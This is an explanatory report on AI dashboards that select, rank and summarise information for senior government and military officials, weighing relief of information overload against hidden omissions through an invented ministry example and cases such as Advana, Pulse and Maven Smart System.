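# AI dashboards and senior officials: whether machine prioritisation relieves information overload or hides what matters

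## How information reaches a senior official, and what can go wrong

An AI dashboard is a screen or briefing in which software chooses, ranks or summarises information for a decision-maker. Governments and armed forces are adopting them for ministers, generals and other senior officials, who receive far more information than they can read. Supporters expect dashboards to reduce the demands on an official's attention and highlight what is critical, but critics worry that officials will stop looking for anything the software leaves out. The disagreement is about machine prioritisation, in which software orders items by estimated importance, so that the official sees some first and others late or never.

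The US armed forces already use one of these systems in wartime. The Maven Smart System combines image recognition, machine learning and data from many sources to help staff identify targets. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, US Central Command reportedly used it in the war against Iran to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it had taken before. They add that most such military systems are still in research and development, and that evidence on how militaries use them is limited.

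### One day's information

Filtering information for senior officials was difficult before AI, and the difficulty is easiest to see in an office that doesn't use it. This example, with invented figures, follows a fictional interior minister whose department is responsible for police, borders and civil emergencies. Between evening and eight in the morning, about six hundred items arrive for her: police logs, weather warnings, embassy cables, asylum statistics, papers that need a signature, press cuttings and letters from members of parliament. She will see almost none of them in their original form. Duty officers discard the routine ones and summarise the rest. Her private office, the few civil servants who manage her day, condenses about eighty of these summaries into a folder of twenty papers with a one-page note on top. During her forty minutes in the car, she reads the note, studies three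 papers and skims five more.

The six hundred items include a two-line message from a regional engineer, reporting that seepage through an old earth dam has risen for the third day running. A duty officer puts it on page four of the regional summary. The private office then cuts that summary to a sentence about road closures. Each person has passed on what looked most pressing, and nobody has been careless, but the minister reaches her desk without having heard of the dam.

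This selection and condensing by aides, analysts and subordinates is the staff filter. Military commanders rely on one too, since patrol reports, sensor feeds and supply returns pass through several layers of staff before the morning briefing. Human staffs lose important information in their own ways, so a dashboard should be compared with them rather than with an imaginary official who reads everything.

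The losses in such a chain add up, because each reader works only from what the previous one passed on. They are also hard for the senior official to notice, because a folder of twenty papers doesn't show whether an important one was left out.

Software can enter the chain at any point. It might sort the duty officer's inbox, draft the private office's one-page note, or run on the minister's tablet. The closer to the original six hundred items it is used, the more people later in the chain depend on its choices, including people who never use it and may not know it was involved.

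### What the official runs short of

Information overload occurs when more relevant information arrives than a person can process in the time available. A minister with ninety pages to read in forty minutes is overloaded. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, describes the same problem among people who monitor the internet, where data arrive too fast for anyone to process, analyse and act on within a reasonable time. Many people respond by subscribing only to the sources they care about. The laboratory acknowledges that this works well up to a point, but the subscriptions themselves grow lengthy and the reader is overloaded again.

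The word "relevant" matters in that definition because an aide can easily discard irrelevant material. Overload begins when the relevant material alone would take more time than the official has. Any remedy must then drop or shorten something that merited the official's attention.

Cognitive load is the demand that a task makes on a person's limited attention and working memory, which holds whatever she is thinking about at the moment. Suppose the minister is comparing four regional tables of emergency shelter places while on the telephone to a mayor. One region counts beds, another counts families, and two of the tables are a day old. Four tables are hardly an overload of information, but comparing them puts a heavy cognitive load on her. A hundred short, simple emails would overload her with information, but the cognitive load would be light.

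A tool can relieve cognitive load or information overload without relieving the other. If software converts the four tables to a single unit, it lowers the minister's cognitive load and still shows her everything. Software that cuts a hundred emails to ten relieves her overload by hiding ninety of them. People who praise a dashboard for "reducing the burden" may mean either, and the risks are quite different.

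All this reading is meant to produce situational awareness, which means noticing what is happening, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. The human factors researcher Mica Endsley formally defined the concept in 1995, and IEEE's *Situational Awareness*, a reference page from the engineers' professional association, lists her three levels as perception, comprehension and projection. For the minister, perception is seeing the seepage figure. Comprehension is understanding that rising seepage may mean water is eroding the dam from the inside. Projection is working out that Thursday's forecast rain will fill the reservoir, so people in the villages below may have to leave by Wednesday night.

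Each level depends on the one below it. An official cannot interpret a figure she never saw, so a bad selection causes harm at the level of perception, before she can apply her judgment and experience. A bad summary can cause harm one level up. The minister would learn nothing about the danger from the sentence "dam monitoring continues", even though it is true.

Endsley's definition refers to elements "within a volume of time and space", which suits the operators for whom researchers developed the idea. A pilot who doubts an instrument can often check another or look out of the window. The minister can't see the dam from her office. Nearly all her perception comes through reports, so she depends more on whoever or whatever selects them. She can also have poor situational awareness while her cognitive load is light, and the morning would still seem to her to be going well.

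### Four tasks a machine can take over

Automation ranges from sorting an inbox to firing a missile. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides it into four classes of task: gathering and sorting information, interpreting it, recommending a decision, and carrying the decision out. Later writers have kept returning to this division.

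| Task | What the machine does | In the minister's office |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering and sorting information | Takes in items from many sources, registers them and puts them in order | Collects the six hundred items in one place and ranks them |
| Interpreting it | Works out from the items what the present state of affairs is | Combines the seepage readings with other measurements and rates the dam "at risk" |
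| Recommending a decision | Picks out a course of action | Proposes that three villages evacuate |
| Carrying it out | Acts | Sends the evacuation order to every telephone in the valley |

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted to give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and to what extent, so they allowed for degrees of automation within each class. The choice matters, they argued, because automation changes the work people do as well as replacing some of it. A private secretary who used to read eighty write-ups and now checks a ranked list is doing a different job and needs different habits.

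An AI dashboard mainly gathers and interprets information. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) describes systems like this, which analyse information, present the results and leave the choice of action to a person. It also allows for the person to use the machine's output as one more source for their own analysis. This seems to be roughly what happens in an office. The minister finds the rating "at risk" in her folder beside the engineer's message, or instead of it, and reasons from there.

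*Humanwashing* (2026) distinguishes automated monitoring, which supplies only information, though a person or system has curated it, from automated action, which supplies directives. In principle, a dashboard only monitors, so the official remains in charge.

Software that only informs a minister can still settle which questions she considers. Herbert Simon, who studied how people and organisations decide, called the first stage of a decision "intelligence". *From Information to Choice* (2023) explains that the decision maker at this stage explores the relevant information, focuses on the key factors and filters out distractions. She simplifies what she has found and generates options only in the next stage, which Simon called "design". Directing attention is therefore already part of deciding. A minister who never hears about the dam hasn't decided against an evacuation, because the question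 never came up.

Informing and recommending overlap. A ranked list is a recommendation about where to look, even if it contains no advice on what to do. Many products also do both, so the classification works better for functions than for whole products. Kahn and colleagues, for example, describe three Ukrainian systems, Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, that consolidate battlefield sensor data for users to query and also offer recommendations.

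*Humanwashing* also objects to the familiar reassurance that there is a "human in the loop". The phrase comes from control engineering, where sensors send information one way and instructions travel back to the machinery. A driver who steers too far to the left, for example, sees the car drift and corrects it. *Humanwashing* argues that decision systems lack this return path. Information comes in from many sources, and nobody routinely expects the outcome to be reported back to each of them. The engineer at the dam doesn't find out that his message stopped at page four, and the minister doesn't know he sent one, so neither has any occasion to correct the other.

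### Highlighting and filtering

Dashboards can prioritise items in two ways. Highlighting marks the important items and leaves the rest in view, while filtering hides the rest. A dashboard that highlights would list all eighty write-ups on the minister's screen, with twelve in red at the top and the one about the dam uncoloured in fifty-seventh place. A dashboard that filters would show only the twelve, and the write-up about the dam would be in an archive.

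Filtering relieves overload more thoroughly, and on very large volumes there may be no practical alternative. Herceg, Allison and colleagues describe one filtering strategy in *Collaborative Exploratory Search for Information Filtering and Large-Scale Information Triage*. It reduces a "dauntingly large volume of information" to a high-precision set suited to focused reading. Precision is the share of selected items that are important, while recall is the share of important items that are selected. High precision does not guarantee high recall, so all twelve items on the minister's screen could be important and the most important one could still be missing.

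Highlighting keeps every item on the list, so somebody may still catch a mistake, depending on how much time they have. A minister with forty minutes is not much more likely to read the fifty-seventh item on a list than one in the archive, though her private secretary, who has the whole morning, may be far more likely to. The difference between highlighting and filtering therefore depends partly on the software and partly on how much effort it takes a particular person to reach the items ranked last. Summaries also filter within an item, because they can leave out an important sentence even when the document stays on the list.

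### Relying too much, and too little

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, instead of searching and checking for oneself. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) describe affected people as monitoring both the machine and the task it performs less vigilantly. They give the example of Jon McNeill, who tested Tesla's Autopilot in 2016 while he was the company's president. He wrote afterwards that he had become so comfortable with it that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls.

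The qualification "more than its accuracy warrants" matters because relying on a list can be reasonable. An official who reads the top item first is behaving sensibly if the list usually gets the top item right. She may still miss something on a given day, but one miss wouldn't show that she was biased. To judge whether she relied on the list too heavily, we would need to know how often it is wrong and how much effort checking would have taken.

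An omission error is missing something important because the machine did not flag it. Suppose a minister's dashboard does not flag an engineer's important message about a dam, so she sees nothing in red for that region and moves on to asylum statistics. If the dashboard shows every message and highlights the priorities, the engineer's message was on the list but she didn't look for it. If the dashboard shows only the priorities, she could have found the message only by searching elsewhere for a problem she had no reason to suspect. Both count as omission errors, though it seems harsh to blame her for the second.

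A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice. The same 2024 brief gives the example of the UK Post Office, where a faulty accounting system showed shortfalls at branch post offices and 736 sub-postmasters were then wrongfully prosecuted. The system was not AI, but the people relying on it accepted its errors despite substantial contrary evidence, and preferred to believe that hundreds of postmasters had turned to theft and fraud. Kahn and colleagues quote one researcher who blamed a "gross failure of management" rather than the technology.

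Commission errors tend to leave evidence to investigate, such as a prosecution or a rescue crew sent to the wrong town. An omission error may leave no evidence until the harm occurs, and if a dam holds despite a missed warning, no one will ever learn of the error. Kahn and colleagues (2026) also cite research that has consistently found that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes are equally bad. An office that learns from complaints and inquiries will probably hear more about the bad advice it followed than about the warnings it never saw.

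Algorithm aversion, the opposite failing, is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is correct. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues write in the same paper that the ship's AEGIS combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, and that the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgment. A general who ignores a real alarm from a dashboard after seeing three false ones makes the same kind of mistake on a smaller scale.

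Kahn and colleagues argue that automation bias and algorithm aversion are distinct, not two ends of one scale, so curing an official of one need not push her toward the other. Strong automation bias does rule out strong aversion, but a person without the bias need not be averse and may trust the machine about as much as is warranted. It is less clear whether a busy official can learn how much trust is warranted when she seldom sees what the machine left out.

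The minister cannot read six hundred items in forty minutes, so somebody or something must leave most of them out. Who or what should choose which ones, and will anyone notice a bad choice?

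## How an AI dashboard selects, ranks and summarises

An AI dashboard connects to sources of data, matches records that concern the same thing, scores each item for importance, cuts the list to a readable length, summarises what remains and displays the result. An important item can drop out at any of these steps. Some products skip steps or leave them to people.

### Connecting sources and matching records

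Some information is lost before the dashboard ranks anything. Suppose the engineer who reported the seepage works for a regional water authority, which keeps its dam inspections in a spreadsheet that nobody has connected to the ministry's system. His message cannot appear on the minister's screen, even if the ranking software is excellent. She would not notice the gap either, because dashboards rarely list the sources they lack.

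A connected source can also fail. For example, renaming a folder can stop the nightly transfer, so that on Friday the dashboard still shows Tuesday's seepage figure. Unless the figure is dated, the minister will think seepage has held steady.

Auditors have documented weaknesses of this kind in Advana, the central data platform of the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War (DoW). The DoW Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW’s Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026) examined Advana's connections to 387 systems that hold non-financial data, on subjects such as logistics and force readiness. It found that Advana had no platform-wide check that the data arrived accurate and complete. When a transfer failed, Advana generated an error message but did not automatically send it to the source system's owners. Owners could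 sign up for these alerts, but the office that runs Advana had not actively told them how, and the owners of at least one system were receiving none. Seventy-eight of the 387 systems had no written agreement on who was responsible for what.

The auditors did not test the data inside the source systems or anything Advana produced from that data, so they did not establish how much information went missing. In the three systems they studied closely, users had written their own checks.

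DoW OIG also recommended a banner to warn users that the data might be inaccurate or incomplete. A deputy under secretary, answering for the office that runs Advana, disagreed, acknowledging that the source systems contained inaccurate and incomplete data but arguing that checking it was beyond Advana's scope and that the people who keep and use each source were responsible for its quality. The auditors replied that they had asked only for a warning, since a decision-maker may not know about the problem. The department has a point, because a platform's operators can't verify every figure in several hundred systems. But they can find out when a transfer has failed, which a general can't do by looking at the screen.

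Once the data arrive, the software has to work out which records concern the same thing. It compares names, dates, places and reference numbers, and links records that agree closely enough. The Pentagon's finance staff rely on this step for their accounts. As Vincent reports in *Major changes to Pentagon’s financial auditing strategy hinge on War Data Platform* (2026), they have combined data from 70 critical systems and use Palantir's Foundry software to reconcile transactions and check that each one moves accurately and completely.

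Software can compare payments by amount, date and account code, but the engineer's two lines contain little more than the name of a dam, which makes mistakes easier. If the software confuses the dam with a newer one of the same name, a normal reading from the newer dam may replace the worrying one. If it fails to link the messages from Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, it records three minor reports instead of one rising trend. It might also delete Wednesday's message as a duplicate of Tuesday's, because the wording is almost identical.

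### Scoring importance

Software can't measure a document's importance directly, so its designers need a stand-in. The simplest stand-in is a score based on written rules. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, explain that traditional military decision aids follow pre-programmed steps and typically give the same output for the same input, for example when calculating an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. A minister's office could write similar rules that give a message ten points if it mentions deaths, five if it comes from an ambassador and five if a newspaper has the story. Anyone can read these rules and see why an item scored low. The seepage message would score zero because nobody has died, no ambassador wrote it and no newspaper has the story.

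Newer systems learn their scoring from data. Developers supply thousands of past items, each labelled as important or not, and the software adjusts its scoring until the results fit the labels. It can then score a message that no existing rule covers. But its scoring depends on where the labels come from. If they record which items the private office put in the minister's folder over the past five years, the software will learn to imitate the private office, including its habit of leaving engineering reports on page four. Labels based on which items preceded a crisis would give the software few examples to learn from, because crises are rare, and perhaps none that involve a dam.

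Learned scores are also harder to question. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe many of these systems as "black boxes", in which people struggle to understand how an input led to an output. The private secretary might see that the engineer's message scored 12 out of 100 and have no way to find out why.

### Deciding where the list stops

Once the items are scored and ranked, someone must decide how many the official will see. A threshold admits every item above a chosen score, so the length of the list varies with the day's events. A top-twenty list is always the same length. On a day with forty important items, it will leave out at least twenty of them, however accurate the scores are. On a day with two, it will include at least eighteen that don't matter. A threshold works better on quiet days, but in a crisis it may admit all forty important items along with many false alarms, and the minister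 will still have only forty minutes to read them.

Recall is the share of important items that the dashboard puts on its list, and precision is the share of listed items that are important. We also need the false-alarm rate, which is the share of unimportant items that the dashboard lists, to calculate how long the list will be.

Suppose 1,000 items arrive in a day, 10 of them matter, and the official can read 20. The table uses invented figures to compare two settings of the same software.

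| | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 1% |
| Important items flagged, out of 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Unimportant items flagged, out of 990 | 49 or 50 | About 10 |
| Length of the list | About 58 | About 16 |
| Precision | About 15% | About 38% |

On the lenient setting, false alarms outnumber the important items by more than five to one, because the 5% false-alarm rate applies to 990 unimportant items.

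The strict setting gives the official a list she can finish, but it leaves out 4 of the 10 important items. The lenient setting leaves out only 1, but she has time to read just 20 of its 58 items. If the list is in no useful order, she will see about 3 important items, half as many as on the strict list.

She does better if the software lists the 58 items from highest score to lowest. Her first 20 will then include the 16 that the strict setting would have chosen, so she will see at least the same 6 important items. The longer list helps only if somebody reads past the first 20. An aide with a free hour could find up to 3 more important items among the remaining 38. Under the strict setting, the aide would have to look for them among the 984 items that the software did not flag.

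Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas better scoring can reduce both. A list of 20 that includes 9 important items has room for only 11 false alarms, a rate of about 1.1%. To reach that rate, the machine would have to cut its false alarms by more than three-quarters without missing any more important items.

Precision is much easier to measure than recall. An office can measure precision by counting how many of the flagged items turned out to matter. To measure recall, somebody has to search the items that the machine rejected, so an office could be satisfied with its list for years without knowing what share of the important items the machine missed.

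### Summarising with a language model

A language model is software that developers train on large amounts of text to predict which words come next. When told to condense sixteen documents, it generates a new, shorter text. A one-page note of 400 words leaves an average of 25 words for each document, so the model must omit most of the detail.

"Seepage reported at an old earth dam" would accurately summarise the engineer's message but leave out the three-day rise that prompted him to write. A model might also merge several items into one sentence about minor problems at public works, omitting the dam's name as well.

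If the documents don't all fit into the model at once, the software can divide them into batches, summarise each batch and then summarise the summaries. The seepage may be in one batch and Thursday's rain forecast in another. Each looks minor by itself, and if the first round of summaries leaves one out, the second round can't connect them.

Readers are unlikely to notice these omissions, because a summary with a missing fact reads as smoothly as a complete one and has no empty cell like the one that might reveal a missing figure in a table. Researchers have begun to measure how often such omissions occur.

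### Displaying the result, and adapting it to the user

An item can pass every earlier step and still not be visible on the screen. A map does not show reports that lack coordinates or whose locations are outside the area in view. A national average can hide poor results in one region.

People also set filters themselves. The US Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces, describes Advana as organising data into "filterable dashboards". If an aide in the minister's office set such a dashboard to show only border posts during a busy week in March and forgot to change it back, it would still leave out the dam in June.

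An adaptive display changes with the user's role, current task, past clicks or measured workload. Role is the simplest to use. In reply to DoW OIG, the department said that Advana sorts its data into more than 2,000 categories, and that the people in charge of each category control access according to a user's approved role. This protects sensitive data, but two officials may see different things on the same platform without realising it.

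A display that adapts to the current task might show shelter places and road closures when a minister opens a flood plan. This would save her time if the flood is the day's main problem, but it could also push an unrelated warning off the screen.

A more ambitious approach is to adapt the display to the user's workload. Hallenberg and Palmgren (2025) tested an adaptive filter for radar operators in *Visualizing AI-Supported Adaptivity in Command and Control Interfaces*, a master's thesis with the Swedish defence company Saab. Under a heavy workload, participants performed better, had better situational awareness and felt more in control with the filter. Under a light workload, their performance and situational awareness were similar with and without it, but they felt more in control without it. This suggests that such a filter should be on only when users are busy.

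The two students made the AI's decisions by hand instead of building a working system. Their test therefore indicates what a filter can do for a busy operator when people have worked out what it should hide. A filter that runs on its own scores might hide the wrong things, and the operator would rely on it most when she had little time to check.

A dashboard that uses past clicks to predict what a user wants can quickly narrow the range of items it shows. For example, suppose the minister's dashboard has twenty places, ten for items about borders and ten for items about infrastructure. She opens half of the border items she sees and three in ten of the infrastructure items. Each night the software divides the next day's places between the two topics in proportion to her clicks on each.

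On the first day she opens five border items and three infrastructure items, so on the second day the software shows her twelve or thirteen border items and seven or eight about infrastructure. She now has more border items to open and fewer about infrastructure, so the next day's list favours border items even more. By the fourth day the split is about sixteen to four, and by the seventh it is about nineteen to one. Her interests haven't changed, and she would still open three in ten infrastructure items, but the software now shows her only about one a day. She will see the seepage message only if the software chooses it for that place.

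This spiral comes from counting clicks without allowing for how many items the user saw. If the software compared the share of each kind she opened, half of one and three in ten of the other, the split would settle at roughly twelve or thirteen items to seven or eight. The ranking would still reflect what she opens rather than what matters. A minister may open an item because a colleague mentioned it, and leave another closed because she learned enough from the headline.

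### Advana and the Pentagon's executive display

Advana, short for "Advancing Analytics", is a shared store of data with analytical tools built on it. In May 2025 it held about 65.7 million gigabytes, according to DoW OIG, and drew on 437 financial and non-financial systems. A May 2021 memo from the deputy secretary of defense, quoted in O'Toole's *Advana / Enterprise Platform Capabilities*, described Advana as the authoritative analytics platform for the secretary, the deputy secretary and their principal staff. Common access to its data was meant to give them a "single source of truth".

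These leaders have their own display, fed by Pulse, an Advana-based program that the department introduced in early 2023. Officials told C4ISRNET (2023) that Pulse would give senior leaders a standard view of whether the department was fulfilling the secretary's priorities and meeting other performance measures. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, said it would feed an "executive analytic dashboard" for her and the secretary (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon chieftains deploy a new data-driven tool to ‘take the Pulse’*, 2023).

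The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) developed Pulse. In a presentation, CDAO (2024) listed four sources of performance metrics: the implementation of the National Defense Strategy, the department's Strategic Management Plan, its performance improvement initiatives and its "business health". Software calculates the metrics automatically and presents them in charts. CDAO's *Business Performance Metrics* lists an overarching dashboard for the secretary among the planned products.

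With Pulse, much of the selection therefore happens when people decide what to measure. A leader can see that a repair programme is running late if somebody has made its schedule a metric. A surprise like the seepage has no obvious place on such a display because no plan includes it. CDAO's *Analytic Tools* claims that Pulse lets senior leaders monitor performance "proactively" and identify where to improve, but CDAO built Pulse. When DoW OIG asked about Advana's non-financial data in general, senior leaders' staff could identify only limited examples of leaders who routinely used it.

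The Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026), a memo of 9 January, split Advana into three programmes. The War Data Platform took over the core data, a second programme supports the department's financial audit, and a third handles the remaining applications. The memo also ordered a review of every existing application, to move or drop those that did not serve the audit or another critical purpose. It is unclear whether Pulse survived. CDAO (2026) announced in June that GAMECHANGER, a well-known search engine for policy documents, would move to GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform.

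In July the Department of War (2026) said the War Data Platform had more than 700 data sources and described a contract to integrate over 1,500. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the audit's 437 systems, since one system may supply several sources. In September the platform received a clean audit opinion on its financial controls, according to a department announcement republished by Newsroom America. The two results are compatible because DoW OIG had looked at non-financial data.

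The department renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, but its programmes continue, according to Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that experts had urged the office to share information with the public, as CDAO used to.

### Maven Smart System

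Maven Smart System shows military staff what is happening in an area of operations. It provides a digital map display, and every US combatant command uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). A combatant command is a headquarters responsible for one region or one kind of operation. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) describes Maven as government-owned software developed by Palantir. The software combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery, maps and other feeds for commanders and analysts.

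Heise's *Palantir* includes a publicity image of the company's display, in which a Chinese base on Woody Island, in the South China Sea, is overlaid with unit symbols, targets and range rings. Palantir supplied the image, so it does not show how the display looks when the situation is confusing.

Before a symbol appears on such a map, software or people have collected the reports, decided which of them concern the same vehicle or building, and judged the result worth showing. The commander sees one symbol where an analyst may have seen four reports, one of which disagreed with the others. A doubtful sighting looks the same as a confirmed one unless the design marks the difference.

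Outsiders can't easily judge what Maven's selection would miss. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that it is often hard to pinpoint which technologies a military decision system contains. Most published figures on Maven come from officials and measure activity rather than recall. For example, officials say it processes roughly six million pages of text each day.

Maven was spreading quickly in late 2026. On 9 March, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg had set the end of the fiscal year in September as the deadline for making it a program of record, which gives it a formal place in the defence budget. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) called the deadline ambitious. From 1 October, a new licence opened Maven to every command in the Marine Corps, including the reserves. The previous licence had covered only certain units on a single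 classified network. According to Terrill, about 5,500 Marines used Maven in the month before an August training summit. The Marines have also replaced their manual process for filing situational reports with a Maven application, so some of the information in the system is now first entered there.

Maven now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting as well as battlefield use, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief (Edwards, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026). Stanley also said that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026).

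A single platform can combine records that used to sit in separate systems, making it easier to connect a fuel shortage with a planned operation. It also removes a way to catch mistakes. An analyst with two independent systems could notice that one showed a convoy and the other didn't. If everyone uses the same system and it has dropped the convoy, the analyst and the general will both miss it.

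## The case for letting machines prioritise

People who build and buy AI dashboards argue that senior officials' offices receive more information than their staff can read, and that the amount keeps growing. Software can process all of it, they say, and connect reports that nobody could keep in mind together, leaving officials with less to read and more time for judgement. The evidence is much better for some parts of this argument than for others.

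### Attention as the scarce resource

The case starts with Herbert Simon's 1971 essay *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*. He argued that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". An organisation that thinks it is short of information will keep collecting more and passing it on, which worsens the shortage if what it really lacks is attention.

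Simon also argued that a computer reduces the load on other people only if it absorbs more of the information they used to receive than it produces. Software that condenses the interior minister's eighty write-ups to twelve would meet this test, but software that adds a daily page of charts to an unchanged folder would not, even if the charts were good.

The Defense Business Board (2022), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, applied similar reasoning to senior defence officials. It held 36 interviews with 48 people and reported that top executives typically review 8 to 12 metrics. It also called for one trusted source of data. Without one, two offices can bring conflicting figures to a meeting, and the person in charge must spend her time working out which to believe.

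A follow-up study examined what an executive dashboard should contain. According to the minutes of the Defense Business Board's December meeting, the study group advised choosing 20 to 30 metrics that would "roll up" into a composite view. That is well above what the typical executive reviews, though few executives run anything as large as the Pentagon. The group wanted an objective individual to choose the metrics, and did not want the choice limited to available data, because an office will naturally measure what it already collects and leave out the rest. The board made a good case for short lists, but it expected a person to decide what went on them.

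### More than any staff can read

*Drowning In Data* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes American intelligence agencies whose drones, sensors and public sources produce data faster than traditional analysis can handle. It warns that collecting so much data can make decisions worse or prevent them.

Col. Jeff Pickler made the same complaint in February 2026, after Dynamic Front, a US Army exercise in Europe that involved 23 NATO countries. Pickler commands the 2nd Multidomain Task Force, which combines long-range weapons with intelligence and cyber operations. He told a press call that the battlefield is "swimming in sensors" while "we are drowning in data", according to the Army's transcript, *Media Roundtable with Brig. Gen. Carpenter* (Wright, 2026). He said no headquarters could hold enough people to process it all. He expected a war in Europe to require the Army to process upwards of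 1,500 targets a day, which he called "beyond the human scope".

The 1,500 figure is a goal. Asked where it came from, Brig. Gen. Stephen Carpenter, Pickler's commander, said the Army wanted a capability so dominant that no adversary would dare attack NATO. He based another figure, 600 to 1,200 incoming missiles and drones a day, on what Russia has done in Ukraine. The Army can choose how many targets it hopes to hit but not how many missiles an enemy fires at it, so some of the overload that Pickler described would come from the Army's own ambitions.

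The argument from volume is strongest for the most senior people, who are also the furthest from the original reports. If each target took an analyst half an hour, the day's 1,500 targets would need 750 hours of work, or about 94 people on eight-hour shifts. A large headquarters could find that many analysts and divide the reading between them. But a commander who had to approve every target personally would have less than a minute for each, even if she worked all 24 hours.

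### Connecting what no one person remembers

Those 94 analysts would see about 16 targets each, and none would see a pattern across the whole set. The minister's office has the same problem. One duty officer reads that seepage at the dam has risen, another reads the rain forecast, and a third once filed an inspection report that mentioned a crack. Software with access to all three pieces of information could show them together.

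In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), who work with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describe the hope that AI will recognise patterns and anomalies that people miss, and process more information without needing sleep. This is a better argument for machines than speed alone. Even IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, which treats these tools as a neglected source of military risk, accepts that the most advanced ones can process information faster and at greater scale than human analysts.

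There is less evidence that the tools already make useful connections. A press report reposted by Business News Orange County (2026) claimed that the AI at Dynamic Front was valuable mainly because it could remember context and patterns that people couldn't. The Army's transcript doesn't include that claim. In it, Pickler talked about volume and automation, and said some of the new systems and processes were still in beta. He called the results so far "pretty successful" but gave no figures.

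Pickler said his team would consider the system good enough if it agreed with a room of analysts on 90 to 95% of targets. That would be reassuring if the analysts are good, but it would not show that the system can find things they miss. If the software correctly connected two reports that everyone in the room had overlooked, this would count as a disagreement, while a mistake shared by the software and the analysts would count as a success. At 1,500 targets a day, the remaining 5 to 10% would be 75 to 150 disagreements, and someone would need to work out who was right in each.

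Software that processes everything may process some of it badly. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how soldiers using the Maven Smart System noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. They noticed because they used the algorithm closely, and a general reading the finished map would have little chance of seeing the same problem.

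### What happens to the time saved

Ukraine's Delta system illustrates the extra time for judgement that supporters promise. It gives commanders direct access to a shared picture of the battlefield, so they no longer depend on intelligence staff for routine updates. According to the Modern War Institute's *From Collection to Decision*, this frees the staff to analyse enemy patterns, make predictions and highlight the most important threats. In this account, the software does much of the gathering and sharing of information, but people still curate the picture. Delta is therefore good evidence for automating routine reporting, but weaker evidence for letting a machine decide what is important.

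Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco see a similar opportunity in American air operations, where staff plan each day's missions over 72 hours and close the target list 36 hours before the aircraft fly. Adding a target after that means taking aircraft from other missions, which forces further changes to the plan. They estimate that software could cut the time needed to assign and schedule aircraft from 12 to 18 hours to a few hours, including time for people to review and revise the result. Planners could then concentrate on difficult missions and on strategy. But nobody has built the software they propose, and they expect that getting the data will be the hardest part, because much of it is in individual units' slides and spreadsheets.

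A headquarters that saves time can use it to think harder about each decision or to make more decisions. Several of the adopters' ambitions suggest they would make more. Probasco reports that Army leaders hope Maven will let units make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. A single commander making all of them would have under four seconds for each, while twenty people who divided them up and did nothing else would have 72 seconds for each.

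Maven's capacity has also grown quickly. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) cites Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on the project. By her account, Maven now receives more than 179 data feeds. It could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. Unless the number of people reviewing targets also grew, each target now gets less human attention. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list this pressure among the risks and warn that leaders who see how fast the software works may underestimate the people and time that complex judgements still need.

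### Twenty people against two thousand

The best-known figure in favour of these systems, from Probasco's 2024 paper, is that about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 people during the 2003 Iraq war. The 20 people belonged to the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice. The corps developed Maven through exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers practise finding, approving and firing at targets. The exercises begin with simulations and end with live rounds against practice targets.

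Probasco wrote that the corps had shown it could match the performance of the 2003 cell, which many regard as the most efficient in US military history. She did not define "performance" or footnote the claim. Her team interviewed unnamed members of the corps, Pentagon staff and contractors, and watched one exercise. The general who championed the project judged it by the efficiency of targeting, so the corps may well have measured speed or output. But Probasco was writing about how the Army developed Maven. She also thought details of a system in active use shouldn't be published, so there may be better measurements that outsiders can't check.

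| | The 2003 cell | The 18th Airborne Corps |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | War in Iraq | Exercises |
| People | A cell that "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff | About 20 in the cell |
| Main weapons | Aircraft | Artillery and other Army weapons, with support from other services |
| Published output | 156 "time-sensitive" and 686 "dynamic" targets attacked | None |
| Published rate of missed targets | None | None |

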